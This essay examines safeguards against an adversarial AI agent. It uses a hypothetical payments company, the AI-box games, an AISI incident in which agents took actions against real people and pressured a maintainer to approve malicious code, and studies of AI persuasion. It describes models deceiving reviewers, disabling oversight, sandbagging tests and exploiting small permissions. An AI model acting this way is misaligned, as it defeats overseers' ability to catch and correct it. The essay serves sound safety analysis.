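# Guarding against an adversarial AI: system security and the overseer's judgment

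## The overseer, the gatekeeper and the untrusted model

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people review, approve or stop what an AI system does. Most oversight guards against mistakes, but a smaller body of work examines what protection would remain if the system tried to defeat the people and software that check it. Writers on AI safety have given two kinds of answer. One relies on a person who will not let an AI talk them into a mistake. The other treats the model as an adversary and assumes that the people who check it are few, tired and fallible. The question is then whether the software, permissions and reviewers together still prevent serious harm.

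Suppose a payments company runs a capable language model as an agent, which means the model uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It writes code, settles disputes with merchants, adjusts the fraud rules and answers suppliers' email, completing about 10,000 tasks a day. Five employees check its work. A careful check takes about twenty minutes, so each employee can check perhaps twenty tasks a day, and the team about a hundred. The other 99% of tasks go ahead without human review.

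With these illustrative figures, random review is probably adequate if the model is merely unreliable. An error that affects one task in fifty will appear about twice in a day's sample, and someone can then look for the cause. But if the model is working against the company, a single task may be enough to cause harm, and a random sample has only a one in a hundred chance of including it, so the company needs some other protection.

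### People who check and people who hold the key

An overseer is a person who reviews, approves or stops what an AI system does. The five employees are overseers, and so is the engineer on call who can shut the agent down at night. A gatekeeper is an overseer whose consent a confined AI system needs to gain access to the outside world. In the AI-box games, one player acts as a confined AI and tries to persuade the other, the gatekeeper, to let it out.

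The payments company has no gatekeeper in this sense. It gave the model access to its systems on the first day because the model needs the payment records to settle disputes about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments, describes the same trade-off. Sandboxing, which prevents an agent from acting directly on the world, is an effective way to limit harm, but it also limits which tasks the agent can do. The review describes human oversight as essential in some safety-critical uses, but limited by how fast people can decide and by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

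### What "working against the company" means

A model is misaligned when it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The word "propensity" is used because "wants" would suggest an inner life, which the argument does not need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the relevant capabilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and makes no assumption about consciousness. "Wish" and "try" are likewise shorthand here for how a model behaves, and do not imply that it is conscious.

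A model can develop such a propensity without anyone intending it. Developers may train a model towards a goal that only approximates what they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. The evaluators were overseers, and the training had rewarded whatever answers they accepted. A model may also generalize incorrectly from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate the level, but it was pursuing a different goal from the one its trainers intended.

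Misalignment differs from misuse, where a person uses a working model to cause harm, and from structural risks, which arise from interactions among many actors and systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives these as common categories and notes that misalignment is closest to what people usually call loss of control. It also argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. For example, a model could do grave harm without controlling anything by corrupting the payments company's ledger until nobody could tell who owed what.

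The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that the severe scenarios require: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that supplies the access and opportunity. An untrusted model is one that is capable enough to cause serious harm and has not been shown to lack the propensity to do so. It therefore meets the capability condition and may or may not meet the propensity condition, while the company chooses the deployment environment.

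Calling a model untrusted therefore means only that there isn't enough evidence to trust it, and even a perfectly well-behaved model may keep the label for as long as it is in use. Testing the model thoroughly before use may not be enough to remove the label, because models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. In some experiments, models also scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their deployment. A clean record could therefore mean that the model behaves well in general, or that it behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested.

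A trusted model is one that people judge unlikely to be working against its overseers. It is usually weaker than the untrusted model, and much of that judgement rests on its weakness, because a model that cannot carry a plan through many steps would be bad at plotting even if its training had gone badly. However, a model too weak to plot may also be too weak to recognise a clever plot in another model's work.

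Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some consider such scenarios implausible. The company can still adopt the adversarial assumption, that the model may be trying to defeat its safeguards, whether or not anyone there believes it. Banks similarly audit their tellers without assuming they are thieves.

### Four routes to harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists persuasion, deception, oversight evasion and agentic capabilities separately among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. At the payments company, each corresponds to a different way of getting past the five reviewers.

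The model might persuade a reviewer to approve a change she should reject. For example, it might propose raising the amount above which a transfer needs a second signature, describe the change correctly, and give a good argument about delays to customers. The reviewer would understand exactly what the change does and approve it anyway.

The model might instead deceive the reviewer. For example, it might describe a software update as routine when the update also contains a few lines that send customer records elsewhere. Her judgement may be sound given what she believes, but her belief is false. Persuasion and deception can overlap, since a persuasive argument can rest on a false claim. A workable test is whether she would still approve the action if she had a full and true description of it. If she would, the problem is persuasion, and if she would refuse, it is deception.

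A harmful action can also escape the overseer's notice. It may be among the 9,900 tasks that nobody opens that day, or the agent may switch off the log that would have recorded it. Researchers have seen simple versions of this in the laboratory. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements to cover it up. Such a strong instruction pushes models towards this behaviour, so the result is better evidence of what they can do than of what they do without one.

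Finally, the agent may cause harm through actions that don't require approval. Suppose it can issue refunds of up to $50 without asking anyone. Two thousand refunds of $49 to the wrong accounts come to $98,000. Each one follows procedure and is recorded, but nobody reads the records until the end of the quarter. The agent can do this without hiding or disabling anything. It needs only access, meaning the channels through which a system can affect the world, and permissions, meaning the actions it has authority to take. Companies tend to widen both over time. Limits cost money and slow the work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that deployers may come under pressure to cut back on such safeguards.

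Suppose that no argument from the model ever changes any of the five reviewers' minds. This blocks persuasion but does very little about the other routes of attack. A reviewer must still form some belief about what the software update does, and she may rely on a summary, test results and a change log that the model itself produced and that may be false. If she refused everything, no false description would win her approval, but the hundred tasks the team reviews would stop, including the good ones. The other 9,900 would go ahead as before, and so would the refunds.

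A gatekeeper, by contrast, can close every path to the outside world with one refusal, but only if the confinement is sound, so that every path requires that person's consent. The payments company had to remove the confinement before it could use its agent at all. Without confinement, the same person refusing just as firmly would close only one of the four routes.

### Control, and how people test it

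In engineering, "control" means managing a running system so that it does what its operators want despite disturbances, usually by measuring and correcting its behavior. A thermostat controls a room's temperature this way. Much of the monitoring that companies put around AI systems is control in this sense. They filter inputs and outputs, log events and look for anomalies, with methods that often have parallels in cybersecurity and content moderation and that apply to almost any system, however intelligent.

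When a highly capable system may try to undermine its controls, researchers treat controlling it as a separate and harder problem. Unlike an open window that disturbs a thermostat, such a system could study the controls first. It might find the company's notes on how it is monitored, work out which kinds of task reviewers usually sample, and put the harmful step in a different kind of task. Correcting the system can also teach it to evade monitoring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, methods that penalise oversight-evading behaviour can lead models to produce outputs that evade the monitoring instead of fulfilling the intended goal.

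Control in this sense is different from alignment. Alignment researchers try to give a model the right propensities, while control researchers leave open whether it has them and study what it could get away with if they were bad. A developer can pursue both. Control is a much younger field, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still called it nascent in February 2026.

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it. One side plays a model that aims to do harm, and the other defends. The attacking side is called a red team, the security term for people or systems assigned to attack so that others can judge the defences. This differs from the more familiar red-teaming of chatbots, where the attacker usually plays a malicious user who wants the model to produce something forbidden. At the payments company, the red team would choose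 which of the day's 10,000 tasks to sabotage and how, and the defenders would try to catch the sabotage with the staff they actually have.

That last condition matters because defenders with unlimited, perfect human review would always win, and nobody would learn anything from the test. The test therefore treats review as scarce and allows for reviewers who examine a harmful action and still approve it. It also has to measure how much useful work still gets done, because a defence that blocked all 10,000 tasks would let no harm through but would be useless to the company.

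A trusted monitor is a trusted model that defenders use to read the untrusted model's work and flag whatever looks suspicious. The audit budget is the limited amount of careful human review available for a given volume of AI work, which at the payments company is a hundred checks a day. Resampling means asking the same model for another answer to check the first.

The outcome may go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. A defenders' victory strengthens that argument more when the attackers were skilled. The setting also matters, because the same model with the same five reviewers might be acceptable if it can only read the payment records but not if it can change them.

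Suppose the company has money for one improvement. It could look for reviewers who stand up well to pressure, train them, and give them real authority to say no. Or it could change the system, either by withdrawing the agent's standing permission to make refunds or by paying for a monitor that chooses which hundred tasks the reviewers open. Neither approach works alone, because reviewers can refuse only the actions the system brings to them, and an alarm helps only if a person acts on it. The disagreement is about whether safety depends mainly on the reviewers or on the system around them.

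## Refusing to be persuaded as a safeguard

A gatekeeper who never gives in to argument would be a very cheap safeguard. People who favour keeping a powerful AI confined have often defended the idea with a short argument:

1. The AI can leave only if the gatekeeper consents.
2. The gatekeeper can always say no.
3. So the AI cannot leave.

This doesn't quite follow. The premises show only that the AI cannot leave without the gatekeeper's consent, and a gatekeeper who can refuse may still agree. The argument needs the stronger premise that she will refuse whatever the AI tells her. Even then, the conclusion is reassuring only if the AI is also unable to do serious harm from inside.

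Defenders of the gatekeeper have a good reason to expect her to refuse, because she can decide before the conversation starts, on grounds that don't depend on anything the AI might say. Many companies similarly forbid their accounts staff to change a supplier's bank details on the strength of an email. A clerk who follows this rule doesn't have to work out whether an email is genuine. She refuses even if the explanation is convincing and the request sounds urgent, so a fraudster gains nothing by writing a better email. In the same way, a gatekeeper who has ruled out release doesn't have to win a debate with the AI, or even understand its arguments, as long as she keeps refusing.

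### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to test this in 2002. His web page on what he called the AI-box experiment described a dispute between two very strong claims. He held that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than any person, could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. His opponents could not imagine how even such an AI could persuade them to release it once they had made up their minds. Yudkowsky answered the objection that a gatekeeper can always say no by arguing that the AI would make her want to say yes.

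The two players talk in a private chat channel. The gatekeeper may resolve to believe anything, as firmly and as far in advance as he likes. If he has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays him a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, for $10, and against David McFadzean in July 2002, for $20. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game to guide future games, and said he had voluntarily followed the rules for the AI player in both of his.

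Both gatekeepers released him. The 2002 page links to the results without stating them, but Yudkowsky reports both wins in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, and a mailing-list reader had already mentioned them in July 2002. In a reply on the same list, Yudkowsky (2002) said the second game took about four hours. It could run past the minimum because the AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper will listen.

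He later played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two, then stopped. These opponents had offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release him, and they struck him as curious rather than sincerely convinced that nobody could.

Yudkowsky's opponents had come close to claiming that nobody who has firmly made up his mind could ever be talked out of it, and a single release is enough to refute that claim. However, the games provide almost no evidence of how often a determined gatekeeper would give in. Even if the five games were a random sample, three releases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was not random, because Yudkowsky played the AI every time and chose his opponents. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Controlled experiments on persuasion by current AI systems are a better guide to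 what such systems can do.

It is also unclear how committed the gatekeepers were. Hal Finney, a contributor to the mailing list, asked what they had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI confined. He suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game so that everyone could see how firm he was, and Yudkowsky agreed to propose this the next time. The stakes may also have mattered, since Russell gave up only $10 by releasing the AI, while the later gatekeepers stood to lose thousands and two of those three held out. But the later gatekeepers also held different beliefs from the earlier ones, and nobody outside the games can tell which difference mattered.

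Outsiders cannot tell why a gatekeeper gave in, because the players may reveal only who won. He may have met an argument he thought sound, grown tired, or decided that a release would make a useful warning to others. Yudkowsky (2002) defended the secrecy on the grounds that readers of a transcript would say they wouldn't have been convinced, and go on believing themselves immune. That is a fair worry, but the secrecy still keeps outsiders from learning what changed the gatekeeper's mind. They have some protection against a dishonest AI player, because, as Yudkowsky (2002) pointed out to a sceptic, the gatekeeper has to announce that he let the AI out.

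### Resolve and security

The written rules isolate one person's resolve by removing nearly everything else that confinement depends on. They assume that only the gatekeeper has the power and the right to release the AI. Yudkowsky notes that a real AI might instead persuade a night janitor with a phone, but the game leaves janitors out unless the players agree otherwise. The players can stipulate that the AI leaves only with the gatekeeper's consent, but people confining a real AI would have to ensure it.

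The definition of release is just as narrow. The gatekeeper must let the AI go voluntarily and knowingly, so tricking him into typing that it is released doesn't count. The gatekeeper still wins his $10 if he accepts a complex blueprint for a manufacturing device or grants a limited internet connection, even where a real AI could obviously use either one to escape.

Other rules make the gatekeeper's position harder than it would be in a well-run laboratory. He has to keep talking for the full two hours. He may not consult anyone, and the AI doesn't also have to convince a committee. If he tests the AI or something it has made, the AI player decides what the test shows. Outside the game, he could give the product to a colleague to test and wait a month for the results.

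The games thus make release easier than in practice in some ways and harder in others, so they are neither a best case nor a worst case for confinement. Yudkowsky listed variants that would come closer to testing security. One had a committee of gatekeepers, and in another the AI player could also win by passing off a dangerous gift, with a third party as judge. He said he didn't have time to run them himself.

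### Rejecting an argument one cannot fault

Suppose the gatekeeper follows every step of the AI's case for release, finds nothing wrong with it, and still refuses. This may look merely stubborn. Philosophers have asked whether such stubbornness can be rational, mostly without AI in mind. Much of their discussion goes back to a paradox that Saul Kripke presented in a 1972 lecture at Cambridge. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes the steps from the version he eventually published.

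If a person knows some claim p, then p is true, so any evidence against p is misleading because it points towards something false. She can work this out, so she knows that any evidence against p is misleading. Suppose she wants above all to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one, which is what will happen if she lets evidence against p sway her. She should therefore resolve now that no future evidence against p will influence her.

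Each step of Kripke's argument looks harmless, but the conclusion would allow people to ignore any evidence against anything they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example of a driver who knows that his car is in the parking lot. A reliable colleague reports seeing a car just like it towed away. By this reasoning, the driver may dismiss as misleading the colleague's report, then the phone call from the towing company, and then the empty space where he left the car.

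The standard reply comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who pointed out in 1973 that people can lose knowledge by learning more. The driver knew this morning where his car was. After hearing his colleague's report, he may no longer know, and then he also no longer knows that the report is misleading. Bob Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* (2019) illustrates this with numbers. Suppose that knowing something requires at least 95% confidence, and that a person starts at 96%. If she is a gatekeeper who believes that release would be dangerous, she puts the odds of danger at 24 to 1. She then meets an argument that she would be twice as likely to meet if release were safe than if it were dangerous. Her odds drop to 12 to 1 and her confidence to about 92%. She no longer knows that release would be dangerous, so she can't use that knowledge to dismiss the argument.

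Harman's reply deals with evidence that has already arrived. Kripke objected that he had meant a resolution made in advance, and the gatekeeper also makes hers in advance. Beddor answers Kripke with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. Because the billionaire pays for the intention alone, there will be no reason to drink the toxin by the afternoon, and anyone who considers the offer can foresee this. Many philosophers conclude that a rational person cannot form the intention. Beddor draws the general lesson that it is irrational to intend to do something that one knows will be irrational when the time comes. By this reasoning, it is irrational to plan now to ignore good evidence, because ignoring it will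 be irrational later.

Avoiding evidence altogether can be rational. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a person's decisions, provided that she updates her beliefs correctly and then maximises expected value. His result doesn't cover someone who expects to react badly to certain evidence. Beddor imagines a reader who knows that he trusts one website too much and reasonably stays away from it. A gatekeeper facing a mind much better at argument than her own has a stronger reason to stay away. On this view, it is rational for her to refuse to listen, but irrational to listen while planning to ignore what she hears. The AI-box rules require her to keep talking for two hours, which leaves her only the second option.

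Jeremy Fantl accepts the conclusion that Kripke found paradoxical, and defended it in his book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, sets out the argument in three steps. First, a person can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even after spending time on an argument against it, when every step seems compelling and she can find no flaw. Second, when she knows something, she should do whatever that fact is a decisive reason to do. Third, the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it raise her confidence in its conclusion. So if she knows that the conclusion is false, she should disregard the argument. Fantl compares this with Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves. A scholar could study them for life, fail to refute them, and never worry that they might be sound.

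Part of Fantl's defence applies especially well to the gatekeeper. He argues that an amateur should expect some bad arguments in an unfamiliar field to seem flawless to her, because she lacks the training to see what is wrong with them. An argument's seeming flawless is therefore only weak evidence for its conclusion. Suppose the AI could build an apparently flawless case for release whether or not release was safe. The gatekeeper would find the case compelling either way, so her finding it compelling is almost no evidence that release is safe. In the numerical example, the argument that was twice as likely if release were safe becomes about equally likely either way, and her confidence stays near 96%. She takes the argument into account and gives it little weight, so she ignores no evidence and doesn't need the sort of resolution that Beddor criticises.

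Nathan Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees with Fantl that people can sometimes dismiss an argument without finding the flaw, but disagrees about why. His example is an article by industry-funded scientists who claim that nobody has established a link between smoking and cancer. A lay reader can dismiss it because she knows what the experts have concluded and who paid the writers. Fantl thinks that a strong sense that something is obviously false can sometimes be enough. Ballantyne replies that such a sense is reliable only if enough evidence from the field has trained it, and an amateur lacks that training. He adds that a reflective amateur should be uneasy. An expert who found the same argument flawless would have to change her mind a little, and the amateur avoids doing so only because she knows less. Fantl answers that the amateur may reasonably presume an expert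 would find the flaw, but concedes that she may lose her knowledge if she learns that an expert looked for it and failed.

Ballantyne's worry is more serious for a gatekeeper than for someone reading about tobacco. Epidemiologists have decades of data on smoking. Nobody has comparable experience of releasing AI systems far more capable than people, so no gatekeeper can have learned her sense of what is obviously dangerous from the results of such releases. Suspicion of the speaker still helps her, since a dangerous AI and a harmless one might both argue for release.

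A further difficulty is that Fantl's principle applies only to people who know they are right. He accepts this, and compares his principle with the rule that a gun is safe to fire if it is empty. The rule is true, but following it can be fatal for people who wrongly believe that their gun is empty. John Biro makes a related point in *"Dogmatism" and Dogmatism* (2022). He argues that people treat evidence according to what they think they know, which may differ from what they know. A gatekeeper who knows that release is dangerous and one who merely feels sure of it will behave alike, so the company that employs them cannot tell them apart by how firmly they refuse.

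The gatekeeper's refusal is easier to justify if it rests on the more modest belief that nobody has yet shown the AI to be safe. That is all "untrusted" means, and she can know it even if she doesn't know that the AI is dangerous. A persuasive conversation doesn't change this. It might raise her estimate of the chance that release is safe from 4% to 40%, but she should still refuse, because a 60% chance of disaster is far too high. If the AI offers something that others can verify, such as a mathematical proof, she can pass it on for them to check. Her refusal at the terminal is then perfectly rational, but the decision has moved to the people doing the checking, and her resolve doesn't help them.

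### The work still has to come out

The usefulness objection challenges the premise that the AI can do no serious harm while confined. A gatekeeper who accepts nothing from the AI might as well switch it off, but if she accepts its work, it affects the world through that work even if she never releases it. The game avoids this problem by stipulation. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player may say "here is one", and both players then assume that the AI has supplied it. Outside the game, a gatekeeper would receive a vial or a formula and would have to find out whether it was a cure.

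A settled refusal is useful when the right answer is nearly always no, as it is to "Will you let me out?" or to an emailed request to change a supplier's bank details. The clerk's rule causes her company little trouble, because a supplier who really has changed banks can confirm it through a telephone number already on file. When the question is whether to approve an AI's work, however, the right answer is usually yes. The reviewers at the payments company would have to approve most of the agent's software updates to benefit from it, and still pick out the rare harmful one. That takes judgment, and reviewers miss errors even when nobody is trying to persuade them.

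The gatekeeper could accept only yes-or-no answers or work that is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify line by line. This reduces the risk, although a single yes can still do harm if someone acts on it. It also makes the system much less useful, the same trade-off that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for sandboxing. The easier a piece of work is to check, the less its safety depends on the checker's strength of will. Even a weak-willed gatekeeper could safely handle proofs if she ran a reliable proof checker every time.

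### Two software maintainers

Two cases from open-source software show what happens when people face this kind of request outside a game. Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project's code, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, decides whether to accept it. The maintainer is an overseer but not a gatekeeper, because the person or program proposing the change is not confined.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 it ran 122 trials in which AI agents from seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 trials in which agents went beyond the simulation and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious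 change to a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

The maintainer's refusal was a success for human judgement, under pressure that nobody had warned them to expect. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm in the real world, but it judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The refusal dealt with only one of the agent's actions. The behaviour ran from 25 to 28 July, and AISI's security staff discovered it when they noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped all the trials within an hour of the alert.

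The incident provides little evidence of how often agents behave this way. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. Mistakes in some of the task instructions also led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution, although it acted similarly in some trials where it had what it needed. AISI could not say when, or whether, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The account also comes from AISI itself, which declined interview requests from *Scientific American* and was still settling the terms of an independent review when it published the report.

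The other maintainer looked after xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in many versions of Linux. Over more than two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements and gradually earned a share of control over the project, while other accounts complained that the maintainer was too slow and urged him to hand over more of the work. Early in 2024, new versions appeared with a back door that could have given the attackers access to a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March while investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. Most users had not yet installed the affected versions.

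As far as anyone knows, the attackers in the xz affair were human, and their method did not require superhuman persuasion. The maintainer received a long run of ordinary requests, most of them reasonable, from someone whose work had been good. A firm resolve never to help an attacker would not have protected him, because he had no reason to think he was dealing with one. He could have stayed safe by refusing to share control with anyone, but he was a volunteer with more work than he could manage, and refusing all help would have harmed the project in another way.

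Two cases cannot show which outcome is more common, particularly since attacks that nobody notices are never reported. But these two differ in ways that probably mattered. The AI agent pressed its request over a few days at most, and its proposal was recognisably malicious. The xz attackers built up trust for more than two years before they used it, far longer than the two hours of an AI-box game. By then the maintainer's judgement had already failed, and the person who caught them was an engineer who had no say over what went into xz Utils and happened to be measuring how long it took to log in.

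## How well current AI systems persuade people

The AI-box games were too few to show how often such persuasion works. Researchers have since measured how far people's opinions move in text conversations with AI systems. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting the data so that readers can check whether the analysis changed afterwards.

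### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged each person's three answers. Each participant then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a person who argued for the position, and answered the same questions again. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

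People's answers can drift between two ratings even if nobody argues with them. The researchers therefore had a control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political subject, and counted only the difference between the groups as persuasion. An effect of 10 points means that people who heard the case agreed with it 10 points more, on average, than the control group did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
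|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Laypeople selected by a tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved opinion by about 13 points. The people they competed against included selected laypeople, who were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 tournament entrants. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions that everyone argued, had about eight paid hours for research and could win £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. When the researchers estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater, none exceeded the AI average.

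The fourth experiment measured donations because changing a rating costs participants no money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

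Other measurements of behaviour are less consistent. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement, and either talked to the AI or read cards that favoured one side. On policy, the AI changed more opinions than the cards and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but had no reliable effect on donations. On investments, it led more people to stake money, but it did not lead more people to consult an adviser. On health, it had no reliable effect on either behaviour, and one version of the AI strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

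Akbulut and colleagues also told some copies of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, this raised the share of messages containing such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not make the model measurably more persuasive. A filter for manipulative language might therefore miss much of what changes people's minds.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They found no lasting effect on donations from either. The fading would not help a gatekeeper whose consent takes effect at once. It might help if release required a waiting period, but the follow-up came too late to show how much of the effect remains after a day or a week.

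### Slowing the AI down

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between the AI and the debaters. They first coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

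The AI had been sending about 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers then limited the AI to a similar length and delay, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The likely explanation is that the AI had been supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limit. Across the human and AI groups, the effect on opinion correlated closely with the number of claims, and more closely than with the number of accurate claims. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. The evidence about claims is only a correlation, however, and because the researchers changed length and speed together, it is unclear which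 mattered more.

These results give a reason to limit how much an AI can say to its guard and how quickly. Software can enforce a word limit and a delay even if the guard is tired or impressionable. But the slowed AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, about 70% of its effect at full speed. That is about as persuasive as a champion debater, so the limit hardly made it safe. A much tighter limit, such as allowing only yes-or-no answers, would presumably reduce persuasion further but make the AI much less useful. A limit on each message may also achieve little if the conversation can continue for weeks, because the AI can make the same number of claims over a longer time.

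The researchers coached the persuaders, so the failure of that coaching doesn't show that training listeners is useless. Other studies have tried to protect listeners.

### Warning the listener

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined experiments in which people were warned that someone was about to try to change their minds. Across 17 studies, warned people's attitudes shifted 0.38 standard deviations less than those of unwarned people who received the same message, a fairly modest effect. In six experiments that varied how much was at stake for the participants, warnings had a large effect (0.92) when the outcome would soon affect them, as a new university exam would, and almost none (0.01) when it would not. A gatekeeper presumably cares a great deal about whether the AI is released, so a warning may work well for her.

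However, people seem to need spare attention to resist persuasion. In three studies that gave participants another task between the warning and the message, the warning made no detectable difference. A warning might also fail to protect a tired gatekeeper facing 300 words at a time.

Some warnings can backfire temporarily. Wood and Quinn found that people often shifted towards a message before hearing it, especially if they expected it to come from an expert. Their explanation is that people who expect to lose an argument agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible. The shift occurred mainly on topics that mattered little to the participants, and it disappeared once the message arrived. Still, it would be unwise to tell gatekeepers that they are about to meet an irresistible persuader.

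Warnings also reduce persuasion by AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings that developers or users can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political opinion by about 48%. Telling people which way the AI would argue had no measurable additional effect. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and in the second experiment the effect of the general warning alone fell just short of statistical significance.

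Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a longer form of training in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. Their 274 participants either worked through an interactive tutorial on how developers train language models or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, recommended a hotel or simply tried to get money out of them. The tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%, which only just reached statistical significance. The odds fell for the charity request as well as for the outright attempt to get money, so part of the effect may have been a general reluctance to comply. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reliably reduce their influence. Apparently people need to know that the AI may be trying to change their minds, and not just that a message came from an AI.

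A gatekeeper could also practice resisting weakened versions of an AI's arguments. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that this kind of exposure helps people resist the full argument, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies this idea to AI and cites a 2010 review by Banas and Rains, who found that the protection extends to arguments the training did not cover. This would matter for gatekeepers because their trainers cannot know what arguments a more capable AI would produce. But the review covered research on persuasion by people, and it is uncertain how far the protection would extend to such an AI.

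### Following an adviser that may be wrong

People often follow an adviser's advice even when they have been told that it may mislead them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. They told quiz takers that their chat partner might be a human or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose that answer 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when a paid human argued for it. These figures overstate the persuasion, because each question had only two answers and some people would have chosen the wrong one anyway.

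Quiz takers became less willing to follow the AI as the quiz went on. Some followed it on only one question in ten, while others followed it every time, whether it was right or wrong.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how people learn to distrust an AI adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations the AI was always right, always wrong, or right half the time, and the fifth measured how much it could still influence them. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the AI that had always been wrong still persuaded them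 48% of the time, and the AI's record made no reliable difference. The consent form had told everyone that the study involved some deception, a much vaguer warning than the one Orchinik and Rand used.

The questions were hard, and in two of the four experiments the last question was the one the participant had felt least sure about. People with a firm view might do better. Jones and colleagues found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion best, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

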